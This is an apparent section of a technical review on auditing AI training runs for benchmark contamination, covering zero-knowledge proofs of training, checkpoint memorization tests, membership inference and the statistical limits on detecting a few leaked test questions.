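Suppose a computation starts at 1 and adds 1 at each step, so that the correct transcript is 1, 2, 3. The person who did the computation, called the prover, finds the simplest polynomial T that has these values at x = 1, 2 and 3. Here it is T(x) = x. The verifier can ask for the value of T at any whole number x, including numbers far beyond the end of the transcript, and check the rule

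T(x+1) − T(x) − 1 = 0

For the correct transcript, the left-hand side is zero everywhere. Now suppose that the last step is wrong and the transcript is 1, 2, 4. The polynomial through these values is

T(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)/2

and the left-hand side of the rule becomes x − 1. This is zero at x = 1, where the transcript followed the rule, and nowhere else. A verifier who picks x at random between 1 and 1,000 will find the error with a probability of 99.9%. With a plain transcript of 18,000 updates, by contrast, a single random check finds a single wrong update with a probability of 1 in 18,000.

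The method works for longer computations because a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, unless it is zero everywhere. The verifier chooses x from a range much larger than d, so it almost always detects a wrong step. For most rules, even a correct computation satisfies the equation only at the steps of the transcript, so in real proof systems the prover has to supply another polynomial to show that the equation holds at every step. The prover must also commit to its answers before seeing the queries, and the verifier has to test that the answers come from a polynomial of limited degree.

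Several research groups have used similar methods to prove that someone trained a model correctly. Their proofs are zero-knowledge, so they reveal nothing about the data or weights beyond the truth of the claim. Tan, Gascón and colleagues note in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025) that existing protocols prove the entire training process, starting from the data and a random seed. *zkDL* (2023) combines proofs for different layers and updates. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), proves training one update at a time and does not require the trainer to fix the number of updates in advance. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how to fold the proofs of individual updates into one certificate for the whole run.

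With such a proof, a trainer who adds one undeclared question to one update will almost certainly be caught. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) states this guarantee for a trainer who swaps in a sample the rules do not allow or skips an update. The guarantee does not depend on how many questions the trainer adds or where.

The verifier still needs a way to check whether the private declared data contain test questions, and a rolling hash would help. The starting weights can also hide earlier training, as in Liu and Sharma's system. Some proofs that need less computation show only that a finished model reaches a claimed result on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation they need does not grow with the number of updates, but they do not show which other data the trainer used.

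### A proposal for very large models

Existing proof systems use exact whole-number arithmetic, while GPUs round their results, so these systems prove a slightly different computation from the one that produced the model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a system that would check the GPU's actual arithmetic, including the rounding. The system is designed for pretraining and has not yet been built.

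Before training, the trainer would publish a hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results, while a separate device recorded hashes of the data passing between computers. This device would make it harder to invent a record of training that never happened. Once the trainer could no longer change the record, the auditor would choose which updates to check. The trainer would then rerun those updates and produce zero-knowledge proofs that the results were correct.

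Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues refer to the PCP theorem, a result in theoretical computer science that lets a verifier check a suitably encoded proof by reading only a few random positions. But their system encodes only the updates the auditor selects, and the record of the whole run remains a plain transcript. They acknowledge that it would catch a single bad update with probability of about k/T, where k is the number of updates checked and T is the total. If the auditor checks 1,000 of 100,000 updates, the probability is 1%, the same as in Liu and Sharma's prototype.

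Their calculations for undeclared data also show the difference between large and small additions. If a trainer uses α times as much data as it declared, spread over the run, and the auditor checks Q random inputs, the detection probability is

P = 1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks are enough to detect a doubling of the data with 99% probability, and 49 for a 10% increase. The twenty questions in the running example increase the data by one part in 4.4 million, so by the same formula, the auditor would need about 20 million checks.

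Even if a check finds one bad update, the trainer may be able to blame a hardware fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that silent errors, in which a chip gives a wrong result without warning, would occur roughly 100 to 1,000 times while training a model with 405 billion weights. They say that telling these errors apart from deliberate changes is an open problem. A trainer who cheats in many updates would find this excuse harder to use.

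They mention proving every update as a possible later upgrade. This would remove the risk of missing a bad update, although each proof might still check only a sample of the update's calculations. According to an estimate they cite, proving a whole run with existing methods would increase its cost about 500,000 times, but they expect their sampled version to add only 2% to 10%.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype of the sampled version to take about three years. The riskiest step is to prove backpropagation, the calculation of the gradients, in the arithmetic that GPUs use. Nobody has yet done this for a language model with even a million weights, and the researchers say they would have to redesign the protocol if it turned out to be impossible.

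## Experiments that test benchmark items for memorization at each checkpoint

A verifier can also look for undeclared test questions by examining the saved checkpoints, without replaying any training. A language model usually predicts a text better after training on it, so training on a test question may lower the model's loss on that question at the next saved checkpoint. The verifier only needs to calculate this loss, which takes far less compute than a replay.

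### How well a model remembers its latest data

Choi and colleagues measure how well a checkpoint W remembers an item d with a memorization score:

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data under W) − L(d, W)

L(d, W) is the loss on the item itself, so a higher score means that the model remembers the item better. The memorization jump is the rise in the score from one checkpoint to the next:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

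Suppose that over one segment the average loss on held-out text falls from 3.20 to 3.18, while the loss on a certain question falls from 3.50 to 3.30. The question's score rises from −0.30 to −0.12, a jump of 0.18. Both scores are negative because the question is harder to predict than average text. This difficulty lowers both scores, so it largely cancels out in the jump.

In the GPT-2 run from the running example, Choi and colleagues calculated the average score of each segment's data at every checkpoint. The score was highest at the checkpoint right after the segment and then gradually declined. The same pattern appeared in a run with two passes through the data. It disappeared when they put the data in an order the run had not used, so the pattern depends on what the model had just trained on.

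The pattern also appeared in Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, more clearly in the larger ones. It was visible with only 1% of each segment's data, and sometimes with 0.1%. It weakened late in training, when the learning rate is low. By then, the jumps for trained and held-out data were hard to tell apart in the smallest model, but the pattern was still clear in the largest model at the last few checkpoints. According to *Position* (2026), the researchers who studied memorization in Pythia predicted that it would be stronger for data seen later in training. The first experiments suggested that the order made no difference, but later work with better methods confirmed the prediction.

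These results are averages over many items. Even 0.1% of a GPT-2 segment is about 490,000 tokens, while the twenty questions in the running example total 2,000 tokens. Most individual items from a segment had a jump above the median, but their jumps overlapped with those of other data.

### Skipped data and added data

The jump can expose a trainer who declared data but never used them. Choi and colleagues find the level below which a small fraction p of held-out items fall, for example the lowest 10% of jumps. Few items that the model has just trained on should fall below this level. If the trainer skipped a fraction κ of the segment, the skipped items behave like held-out data, so at least κ · p of the segment's items should fall below it. Therefore

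κ ≤ (share of declared items below the level) / p

If 1% of the declared items fall below the 10% level, the trainer skipped at most 10% of the segment. If 6% do, the trainer skipped at most 60%. The second result is a reason to replay the segment, though it does not prove that the trainer skipped anything.

In the GPT-2 experiments, Choi and colleagues removed 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data and tested 1% of the declared items. The limit was close to zero for honest segments, which distinguished them even from segments with 5% of their data missing. The limit was not tight for the Pythia model with 70 million weights, but for the model with 1 billion weights it was only about 5% in honest segments, even with 5,000 updates between checkpoints.

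A similar test checks the order of the data. If a segment's declared data are no different from the rest of the training set, each sampled item has a 50% chance of a jump above the median, and the probability that at least 60 out of 100 are above it is about 3%.

Neither test detects added data, because both cover only the declared data. When Choi and colleagues added data to GPT-2 segments, their memorization test showed no difference.

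### Testing every question at every checkpoint

With a public benchmark, the verifier knows which undeclared items to look for and can calculate the memorization score of each question at every checkpoint. The GPT-2 run has 19 checkpoints, including the starting weights. For a benchmark of 198 questions with 100 tokens each, the number of tokens to evaluate is

198 · 100 · 19 = 376,200

This is less than one training batch. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text, so the whole test takes about a quarter of the compute of one of the 18,000 updates. Replaying one segment takes the compute of 1,000 updates. The test also covers every segment, so a trainer can't avoid it by putting all the questions in a segment that the verifier doesn't replay.

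The local memory effect suggests that the test would work, but no published experiment appears to have tried it with benchmark questions on a language model's checkpoints. Wang and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which developers release more intermediate checkpoints so that others can monitor contamination at each stage of training, but they did not test it.

Researchers use earlier checkpoints in membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular item. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the checkpoint before fine-tuning. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) uses an early checkpoint from the same run, and recommends this for internal audits because outsiders rarely have such checkpoints. A verifier with the training transcript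 would have access to all the checkpoints from the run.

The closest experiment is in Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, which compares a model's loss on an item just before and just after the item may have entered training. The reason for using two consecutive models is easiest to see with a running average. If the average of the first 40 values is 5.0 and the average of the first 50 is 5.2, the last ten values must average

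(50 · 5.2 − 40 · 5.0) / 10 = 6.0

An unusual value among those ten noticeably changes this average, however many values come later, but its effect on the final average shrinks as more values come in. Michel and colleagues prove that, for running averages, all the evidence about an item is in the step where it entered. They derive a similar result for simple gradient descent, but it does not hold exactly if several updates separate the two models or the optimizer keeps a memory of past gradients. Both are true of the GPT-2 run.

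Their experiments used small image classifiers and other simple models. To make the inserted item easy to detect, they chose the one with the most unusual gradient out of 1,000 candidates. Tests limited to the steps where the item might have entered were more powerful than tests that had to search all the steps for the largest change, as a verifier looking for undeclared questions must. A test that compared the change in the weights with the item's gradient did better than one based on loss alone. A verifier has the weights and could run this test too, although it would take more compute for a large model.

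### The trace of a single exposure

Several 2026 experiments measured how much a single exposure changes a language model's loss. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 models with the GPT-2 architecture and 124 million weights, the same size as in the running example. In some runs, they replaced one row of the batch at update 200 of 9,536 with text containing a 194-token passage. Two groups of eight models saw different passages in otherwise identical rows. Fifty updates later, each group had a lower loss on its own passage than the other group did, by 0.039 for one passage and 0.044 for the other, and the difference had the same sign for all eight random seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference.

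A drop of 0.04 raises the probability of a typical token by about 4%, for example from 10% to 10.4%. The experiment does not show how much of the difference would remain after 1,000 updates, when the verifier in the running example gets its next checkpoint.

The immediate drop in loss does not depend on whether the model eventually memorizes the text. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) simulated updates at various Pythia checkpoints, using batches that included the sequences under study. Each update lowered the loss both on sequences that the final model could reproduce and on those it could not.

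In the largest of these experiments, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion weights, and replaced 0.2% of the original chunks of text. From each of 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, they chose one at random to include in training. They compared this run with the developers' original run, which used the same data apart from the replaced chunks.

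For documents that the model had not seen before, one exposure lowered the loss at the end of training by an average of 0.022 relative to the other document of the pair. The difference had the expected sign in 85% of pairs, but it varied so much that a test set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents recognized only 3.8% of the exposed ones.

Banaei and colleagues also calculated the loss at 24 checkpoints, 1,000 updates apart. The average effect was close to zero until the document entered training, then rose sharply and declined. The known-item test relies on this pattern. At the first checkpoint after exposure, the effect was 0.084 for documents that entered in the first 4,000 updates and 0.022 for those that entered after update 20,000, when the learning rate was close to zero. The effect was 68% of its peak between 1,000 and 2,000 updates after exposure, and 19% between 12,000 and 16,000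 updates after.

Fading between checkpoints is therefore probably a modest problem in a run like this one. If a trainer inserts the questions right after a checkpoint, the model has 1,000 updates to forget them before the next one, but most of the effect could remain. The trace could fade faster early in pretraining, when the model changes quickly and when the GPT-2 experiment inserted its passage. Testing at checkpoints is still much better than testing only the finished model. A loss test on finished models that had seen benchmark items once or twice during pretraining did no better than guessing, according to figures in *Excess Separability* (2026).

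### False alarms

Testing every question at every checkpoint gives many opportunities for false alarms. With 198 questions and 18 intervals between checkpoints, the verifier makes

198 · 18 = 3,564

tests. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest run produces about 36 alarms. If the verifier treated each one as proof of cheating, every honest trainer would fail.

A stricter threshold does not solve this. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the run at 5%, the false-alarm rate per test would have to be about 1 in 71,000. When Banaei and colleagues lowered that rate from 1% to 0.1%, the share of documents their test detected fell from 3.8% to 0.19%. At 1 in 71,000, it would probably detect almost none.

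Counting alarms in each interval is more promising. With honest training, an interval has about two alarms on average. If alarms are independent, an honest run has about a 2% chance of eight or more alarms in any of its 18 intervals. Leaking twenty questions into one segment would reach this threshold only if the model remembers them fairly well. The table combines this calculation with the detection rates Banaei and colleagues measured for scientific papers that a model had seen different numbers of times.

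| Times seen | Share recognized at a 1% false-alarm rate | Expected alarms if 20 of 198 questions leaked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 1% | 2 |
| Once | 6% | 3 |
| Twice | 14% | 5 |
| 4 times | 41% | 10 |
| 8 times | 79% | 18 |

The middle column is only a rough guide because the copies were mostly spread over the run rather than in one segment, the model was at the end of training, and each rate for repeated papers comes from only about 100 pairs. Still, the repetition that makes a question detectable also makes it more likely to help the trainer. Bordt and colleagues saw clear accuracy gains from four exposures but not from one.

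If the trainer spreads the repetitions over several segments, the question's score jumps slightly in each one. The verifier can add up these jumps by comparing the question's scores at the first and last checkpoints. This works less well if the model has time to forget the early exposures.

The length and type of the text also affect the test's accuracy. For long scientific papers, the test was much less accurate when it used only the first 16 tokens than when it used 4,096, which is a disadvantage for a verifier whose questions have 100 tokens. But the easiest texts to recognize were short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. With a threshold set specifically for such posts, the test recognized 52% of them after one exposure. If multiple-choice questions behaved like these posts, twenty leaked questions would produce about 12 alarms instead of three.

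### Related material and control items

Alarms are not independent if the declared data contain material related to the benchmark. For example, if a segment contains many physics textbooks, the model's loss may fall more on all physics questions than on average web text. The verifier will then see a group of alarms even though none of the questions was in the training data.

Banaei and colleagues inserted text that was about 90% scientific papers. The loss on other papers, which neither model had seen, fell by 0.042 relative to the original run, almost twice the 0.023 reduction from a paper being in the training data itself. When they compared groups of 13 unseen papers with StackExchange posts, the test falsely flagged the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers would not help, because the error affects all of them.

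The verifier can correct for this by subtracting the average jump of control items, which are comparable questions known not to have been in training, instead of the average for held-out web text. The physics textbooks should lower the loss on control and benchmark items by about the same amount, while a leak affects only the benchmark items.

Good control items are hard to get because they should match the benchmark in subject, format, length and difficulty, and newly written questions may differ in ways that nobody notices. Benchmark developers could solve this in advance by writing twice as many questions as they need and publishing a random half. The random split would reproduce the coin flip in the experiment, but the unpublished half would have to stay secret for as long as anyone wanted to use it as controls.

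Speck and Shepard found that, at the end of training, one of the largest differences between models with and without an inserted row was on a passage that was in neither group's training data. Using models without an inserted row as the baseline could therefore have led to a false conclusion, even in a carefully controlled experiment. They avoided this by comparing two groups that had both received an inserted row.

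### Pooling questions

Averaging over many questions reduces the noise. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of recognizing that a set of documents was in training, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number depends on the average difference within a pair divided by its standard deviation, which was 0.71:

n ≈ (2.49 / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

Rounding up gives 13. The 2.49 comes from the chosen chances of success and false alarm.

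This required comparing the model with an almost identical one that had not seen the documents. A model trained on the same data in a different order worked nearly as well for this comparison and needed 14 pairs. The checkpoint from before the 50 billion tokens was much worse, lowering the ratio to 0.27 and raising the number of pairs to 87, because the model had changed in many other ways since then. The known-item test also uses an earlier checkpoint, but only one segment earlier, so the model has changed less and the trace is fresher. Its ratio could be higher or lower than these, and only an experiment could show which.

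The calculation also assumes that every document in the set was in training. A verifier does not know which questions a trainer picked, so it has to average over all 198, and the ones that did not leak dilute the effect. If k questions leaked into one segment and each question has one control item, the average for that segment rises by

k · 0.71 / √198

standard deviations. For twenty questions, this is 1.0, which is well within ordinary variation. To have an 80% chance of recognizing the segment, with a 5% chance of a false alarm anywhere in the run, about 72 of the 198 questions would have to leak. Pooling is therefore a good way to detect a trainer who used the whole benchmark, and a poor way to detect one who used a handful.

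### Using alarms to choose segments for replay

An alarm can still be useful as a reason to replay a segment. Choi and colleagues' protocol already has a list of suspicious segments to replay, and the verifier could add segments where benchmark questions had the largest average jump relative to their control items.

The table shows how much this could help if all the leaked questions are in one of 18 segments and the verifier replays the three segments with the highest averages. Three segments chosen at random would include the one with the leaked questions 17% of the time. The table's figures are original calculations that treat the averages as normally distributed and use the two ratios from the OLMo experiment.

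| Leaked questions out of 198 | Ratio of 0.71 | Ratio of 0.27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 20 | 49% | 27% |
| 50 | 92% | 47% |

Even a weak signal can raise the detection probability with almost no extra computation, because it only has to move the segment containing the inserted items up the list of segments to replay. For twenty questions and the higher ratio, three guided replays are about as effective as nine random ones, but for five questions the improvement is small. The verifier should keep some replays random, since a trainer who knows the test may find a way to keep the jumps small.

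Replaying a segment also gives the verifier a better baseline for the benchmark questions: a model trained on only the declared data. The verifier can calculate each question's loss under both the replayed and the recorded checkpoint. If the recorded checkpoint has a lower loss on certain questions, those questions may have been added to the training data. This comparison could help when hardware noise makes the distance between the two sets of weights hard to interpret.

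The OLMo experiment suggests that the comparison would be fairly sensitive. On unseen documents, the difference between two honest runs with the data in different orders had a standard deviation of only 0.0075, about a third of the average effect of one exposure. Short questions would be noisier than whole documents, and nobody has tried this comparison with benchmark questions.

### Reworded and private questions

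A trainer can weaken the known-item test by training on a different version of the question. Banaei and colleagues inserted papers as LaTeX typesetting code, then measured the loss on text extracted from the PDF files. The effect on the PDF text was about 35% as large as on the LaTeX text, with a wide margin of error. A paraphrase or translation changes the text far more, so training on one might have an even smaller effect on the loss on the original question. Wang and colleagues found that when advanced reasoning models had trained on benchmark questions with step-by-step solutions, existing memorization tests on the finished models detected very little.

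The verifier can test several versions of each question, such as the evaluator's own format, the question with only its correct answer, and paraphrases. Each version adds 3,564 tests and more false alarms. It makes sense to test the evaluator's format first because a trainer has a reason to use it. In Opoku and Banahene's fine-tuning experiments, the wrong format lowered the score on leaked questions.

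Private benchmarks are a different problem because the verifier may not have the questions. A trainer could still have them, for example if an evaluator sent them to the trainer's own servers to test an earlier model. The benchmark's owner would then have to either give the verifier the questions or run the test on the checkpoints itself. Either way, one side has to trust the other with valuable questions or checkpoints, unless they use a secure computer that neither controls alone.

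### Traces of the training order

A finished model also keeps a faint trace of the order in which it saw its data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this trace to show that one model derives from another. "Palimpsestic" refers to palimpsests, manuscripts whose earlier writing remains faintly visible under later text.

The test takes a random sample of sequences from a training run and calculates the probability the model assigns to each one. It then measures the rank correlation between these probabilities and the sequences' positions in the run. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. Developers usually shuffle their data, so a model unrelated to the run should show no correlation except by chance, and the test can calculate exactly how likely a given result would be for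 such a model. Subtracting the predictions of a second, independent model removes some of the variation in difficulty between sequences and reduces the amount of text needed about tenfold.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested models from the Pythia and OLMo families, and small models they trained on simple stories. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights, the probability of a chance result was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. The correlations were typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. The appendix describes samples of 100,000 sequences for Pythia (6.4 million tokens) and at least 1 million for OLMo (at least 64 million tokens), with 64 tokens per sequence. The main text gives smaller totals of 100,000 and 5 million tokens.

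The test exposed one false statement about training data. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was supposed to have trained on a deduplicated version of the dataset. Its predictions showed no correlation with the order of examples in that version, but a very strong statistical match with their order in the version with duplicates. This was probably a labelling mistake, but the same test could catch a trainer who declared the wrong dataset or the wrong order.

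This test cannot find a few added questions. They have no position in the declared sequence, and adding 2,000 tokens to 8.85 billion leaves the correlation for the rest practically unchanged. A verifier could not run the test on the benchmark alone either, because detecting a correlation of 0.01 with 80% probability takes about 62,000 sequences. Even a correlation of 0.1 takes about 620, three times as many as a 198-question benchmark contains.

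Training also leaves a trace in a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on six datasets, one after another. Its average activations for the datasets lined up in the order of training, and the order was still visible after 30 more passes through a mixture of the data. These averages cover whole datasets used in separate stages of training, so they are weak evidence that a verifier could tell when a model was trained on a single question this way.

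## Statistical tests on the finished model

A verifier without the training transcript can test only the finished model, and for most commercial models it can see only the answers. One optimistic argument is that this is enough. A leaked question can raise the score only if the model retains some information about it at the end of training, and a good enough test should detect that information. If the model retains none, the leak did no harm and missing it doesn't matter. If this argument is right, the verifier would not need to replay any training, and a trainer would gain nothing by hiding the questions in one short segment.

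Even if the model remembers the inserted items, a statistical test may not be able to detect it. Some questions are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them, and a test has to separate this predictability from the effect of exposure. The test may also measure a different kind of memory from the one that helps the model answer.

### Membership inference

Without earlier checkpoints, membership inference has to use the finished model's behaviour to guess whether the model was trained on a particular text. The simplest method measures the model's loss on the text and treats a low loss, which means the model predicts the text well, as a sign that it was trained on it. Other methods try to correct for the difficulty of the text, for example by looking only at the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. Researchers grade these methods by their AUC, the chance that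 a randomly chosen text from the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

Several early studies reported values around 0.8, but their seen texts were older than their unseen ones, so the methods could succeed by picking up differences in topic or date. *Excess Separability* cites a classifier that did well on such comparisons without using the model. It also cites tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, in which the usual methods barely beat guessing once the two sets of text were alike. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds fair comparisons from public checkpoints, using training data from before a checkpoint as seen text and training data from after it as unseen text.

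Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, measured how well membership inference works with far more compute than anyone would normally use for it. They trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, each on a random half of a pool of web text, so about half of the models had seen any given text. The method then checks whether the target model's loss on a text better fits the losses of the reference models that had seen it or of those that hadn't.

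With 128 reference models, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70 for target models that made one pass through a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. Doubling the number of reference models hardly changed it. Repetition helped more, since a model with 44 million weights gave an AUC of 0.74 after two passes through half the data, compared with 0.62 after one pass through all of it. Texts seen late in training were also easier to recognize.

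No verifier would use this method on a large model, because training 128 reference models of the same size takes about 128 times the compute of the original run, and replaying the run once would be more informative. The result is useful as an estimate of the most that tests that use less compute could achieve on text the model saw once.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out a possible conflict with their own finding that a single copy of the MATH test set lowers the loss below the fitted floor for clean data. If one copy has such a large effect, it seems that seen questions should be easy to recognize. They leave the conflict to future work, but both results can be true. Suppose that one exposure lowers the loss on each problem by 0.05 standard deviations. The AUC for a single problem is then 0.51, which is almost useless, but the average over 5,000 problems moves by

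0.05 · √5,000 ≈ 3.5

standard errors, which is hard to miss. Part of the drop on MATH may also come from learning the general style of the solutions. In the experiments of Hayes and colleagues, seen and unseen texts came from the same pool, so a gain of this kind cancels out.

### Memory and benefit at different doses

If the hopeful argument is right, a leak should become detectable at about the dose where it starts to raise the score. The pairs of models trained in *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) make it possible to check this. Both models in a pair trained on the same text, but one also trained on questions from several benchmarks, with 1 to 256 copies of each.

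Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used a contaminated model and a clean one, each with 8 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. They drew sets of 500 questions, 30% of which were in the contaminated model's training data, and compared the two models' scores. The table shows the results for MMLU. The last column divides the error by 0.3 to estimate the gain on each question that was in the training data. This estimate is probably too high in the first row, where much of the error may be chance variation between the two models.

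| Copies of each seen question | AUC of the best test | Error in the score | Gain per seen question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.8 points | at most 6 points |
| 16 | 0.79 | 6.4 points | 21 points |
| 64 or 256 | 1.00 | 13.1 points | 44 points |

The two ends of the table support the argument. Heavy repetition produces a large gain and is easy to detect, while one copy adds little and is nearly undetectable. With one copy, even comparing each question's loss with the clean twin's gave an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.56 on three benchmarks.

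The middle row is a problem for the argument because one such question is not enough evidence for a verifier to accuse anyone. Training on sixteen copies of a question raises accuracy on it by about 21 points, yet a randomly chosen unseen question still looks more familiar than a seen one 21% of the time.

How much a model has memorized is also a poor guide to how much the trainer gained. The score was only 0.5 points too high when the heavily repeated questions were ones the clean model found easy, but 29.2 points too high, out of a possible 30, when they were hard. A trainer who leaks only hard questions therefore gains far more from the same number of memorized items. Memorization can even lower scores. In the *Hubble* experiments, Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, in multiple-choice form. The more copies the model had seen,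 the worse it did on the same questions in fill-in-the-blank form.

### Five seen questions out of 500 or 30

A verifier usually wants to know whether the model saw any of the benchmark, and can add up weak evidence from many questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate how many questions this takes. They assume that the model saw an unknown share α of the benchmark. If P₀ is the distribution of test results for unseen questions and P₁ the distribution for seen ones, a question chosen at random from the benchmark follows the mixture

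Q = (1 − α) · P₀ + α · P₁

Suppose the verifier gives each of m questions a score, such as its loss, and takes the average. The efficacy e of the score is the difference between its averages for seen and unseen questions, divided by its standard deviation for unseen ones. A leak then moves the benchmark's average by α · e · √m standard errors. For an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate, this shift has to be about 2.49, so the verifier needs

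m ≈ ( 2.49 / (α · e) )²

questions. If the trainer leaks half as large a share, the verifier needs four times as many questions.

To measure e for benchmark questions, Shihab and colleagues continued training a 160-million-weight Pythia model on ordinary text mixed with four copies each of 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They compared these with 200 SQuAD questions they left out. Over three training runs, e averaged 0.74 for questions with the exact original text.

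With this value, the shift for five seen questions out of 500 is

(5/500) · 0.74 · √500 ≈ 0.17

and for five out of 30 it is

(5/30) · 0.74 · √30 ≈ 0.68

Both are far below 2.49. The table gives the consequences, calculated from the same formulas.

| | 5 of 500 | 5 of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection probability at a 5% false-alarm rate | 7% | 17% |
| Questions needed for 80% detection at the same share | 113,000 | 410 |
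| Seen questions needed for 80% detection in a benchmark of this size | about 75 | 19 |

The same five questions are easier to detect in the shorter benchmark because fewer unseen questions dilute them. This helps the verifier a little, since a handful of questions can noticeably raise the score only on a short benchmark. But a 30-question benchmark cannot supply 410 different questions, and repeating a question does not provide new evidence.

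A cleverer score might do better, so Shihab and colleagues also prove a limit for every possible test. Let r be how many times more likely a given result is for a seen question than for an unseen one, and let ρ² be the average of (r − 1)² over unseen questions. If seen and unseen questions give the same results, ρ is zero, and no score can have an efficacy above ρ. If the model saw k of the m questions and the verifier doesn't know which, then, averaged over the possible choices of k questions,

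detection probability ≤ false-alarm rate + ½ · √( (1 + kρ²/m)^k − 1 )

If ρ were 0.74, meaning that the loss already captures all the evidence, the second term would be

½ · √( (1 + 5 · 0.548/500)⁵ − 1 ) ≈ 0.08

for five questions out of 500, and

½ · √( (1 + 5 · 0.548/30)⁵ − 1 ) ≈ 0.37

for five out of 30. With a 5% false-alarm rate, no test could then detect the leak with a probability above 13% or 42%. The true ρ may be higher. At ρ = 2, the limit for 500 questions is still only 28%, but for 30 questions the formula no longer rules anything out.

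On a short exam, the hopeful argument fails in a range of doses that a trainer could plausibly choose. The AUC of 0.79 for sixteen copies corresponds to an efficacy of about 1.1, if the scores of seen and unseen questions follow bell curves of equal width. If AIME questions behaved like those in MMLU, leaking five of the 30 would add about one correct answer, or 3.6 points, and a test of the average would detect the leak only about a quarter of the time. The argument is more reliable for very heavy repetition, where each seen question stands out by itself and the verifier can look at the most extreme scores instead of the average.

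### How well the calculation works in practice

Shihab and colleagues tested the formula for m by continuing the training of small models on 700 news or encyclopedia articles and comparing these articles with 700 others from the same source. Nine combinations of model and source passed their check that the two groups of text were alike. In all nine, the formula gave too few items to reach the intended 80% detection rate, and the actual rate was between 1% and 74%. The required number was typically about 1.7 times the number the formula gave.

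They suspect that the formula's bell-curve approximation breaks down for small samples, though they did not isolate the cause. Simulating the actual test gave better plans, with detection rates of 79% to 92% in eight of nine cases and no recommendation in the other. The figures for a 30-question exam are therefore rough, and may be too favourable to the verifier.

Benchmark questions were also much harder to recognize than articles. In a related experiment with the same number of copies, efficacy was about 2 to 5 for Wikipedia articles but only about 0.5 for SQuAD questions. A verifier should be wary of detection rates measured on long documents.

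Detection also depended on the form of the leak. In five further runs, Shihab and colleagues paired each contaminated model with one that had the same additional training without the questions. Relative to the clean model, the gap between leaked and unleaked questions was 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with shuffled words. For models trained only on the answers, the gap was indistinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the experiment, without the clean models, had suggested a small effect. The experiment didn't measure accuracy, so training on answers alone may not improve it either.

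### Clean controls

The calculation depends on control items, and if there are few of them, they add noise of their own. With n controls, the formula for the shift has to use

m′ = 1 / (1/m + 1/n)

in place of m. For an exam with 30 questions and 30 controls, m′ is 15, and the chance of detecting five seen questions falls from 17% to 12%. Earlier exams would be the obvious controls, but they are public and may also be in the training data.

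Controls that differ from the benchmark are a worse problem than having few controls. In six of Shihab and colleagues' comparisons, the seen and unseen texts came from different sources, and a classifier that read only the texts could separate them with an AUC of about 0.95. A test could have appeared to detect training data there without measuring anything about the model. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) found in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* that such problems are common. Existing methods gave the right result in only 201 of 335 audits. One method raised false alarms when the benchmark and the controls differed, and another had too little statistical power at the size of a typical benchmark.

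If the developer cooperates, the verifier can create good controls during training. Wei and colleagues propose "spiking", in which the developer trains on a random selection of test questions, with a known number of copies of each. Because the selection is random, the seen and unseen questions are comparable. In their simulations, ten spiked questions were enough to calibrate a simple memorization test for heavily repeated questions, and questions from one benchmark often worked for calibrating a test on another. A verifier could require spiking as part of an agreement, but it would only show how much the model memorizes at the chosen numbers of copies. It would not make five lightly repeated questions stand out from unseen ones.

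Shihab and colleagues also devised a guaranteed lower bound on the share of questions a model has seen. It makes far fewer assumptions about how the scores behave, but it never rose above zero in their experiments. Certifying that a model had seen 10% to 20% of a benchmark would require roughly 3,500 to 79,000 questions, plus as many controls.

### Tests that use the answers or the order of the questions

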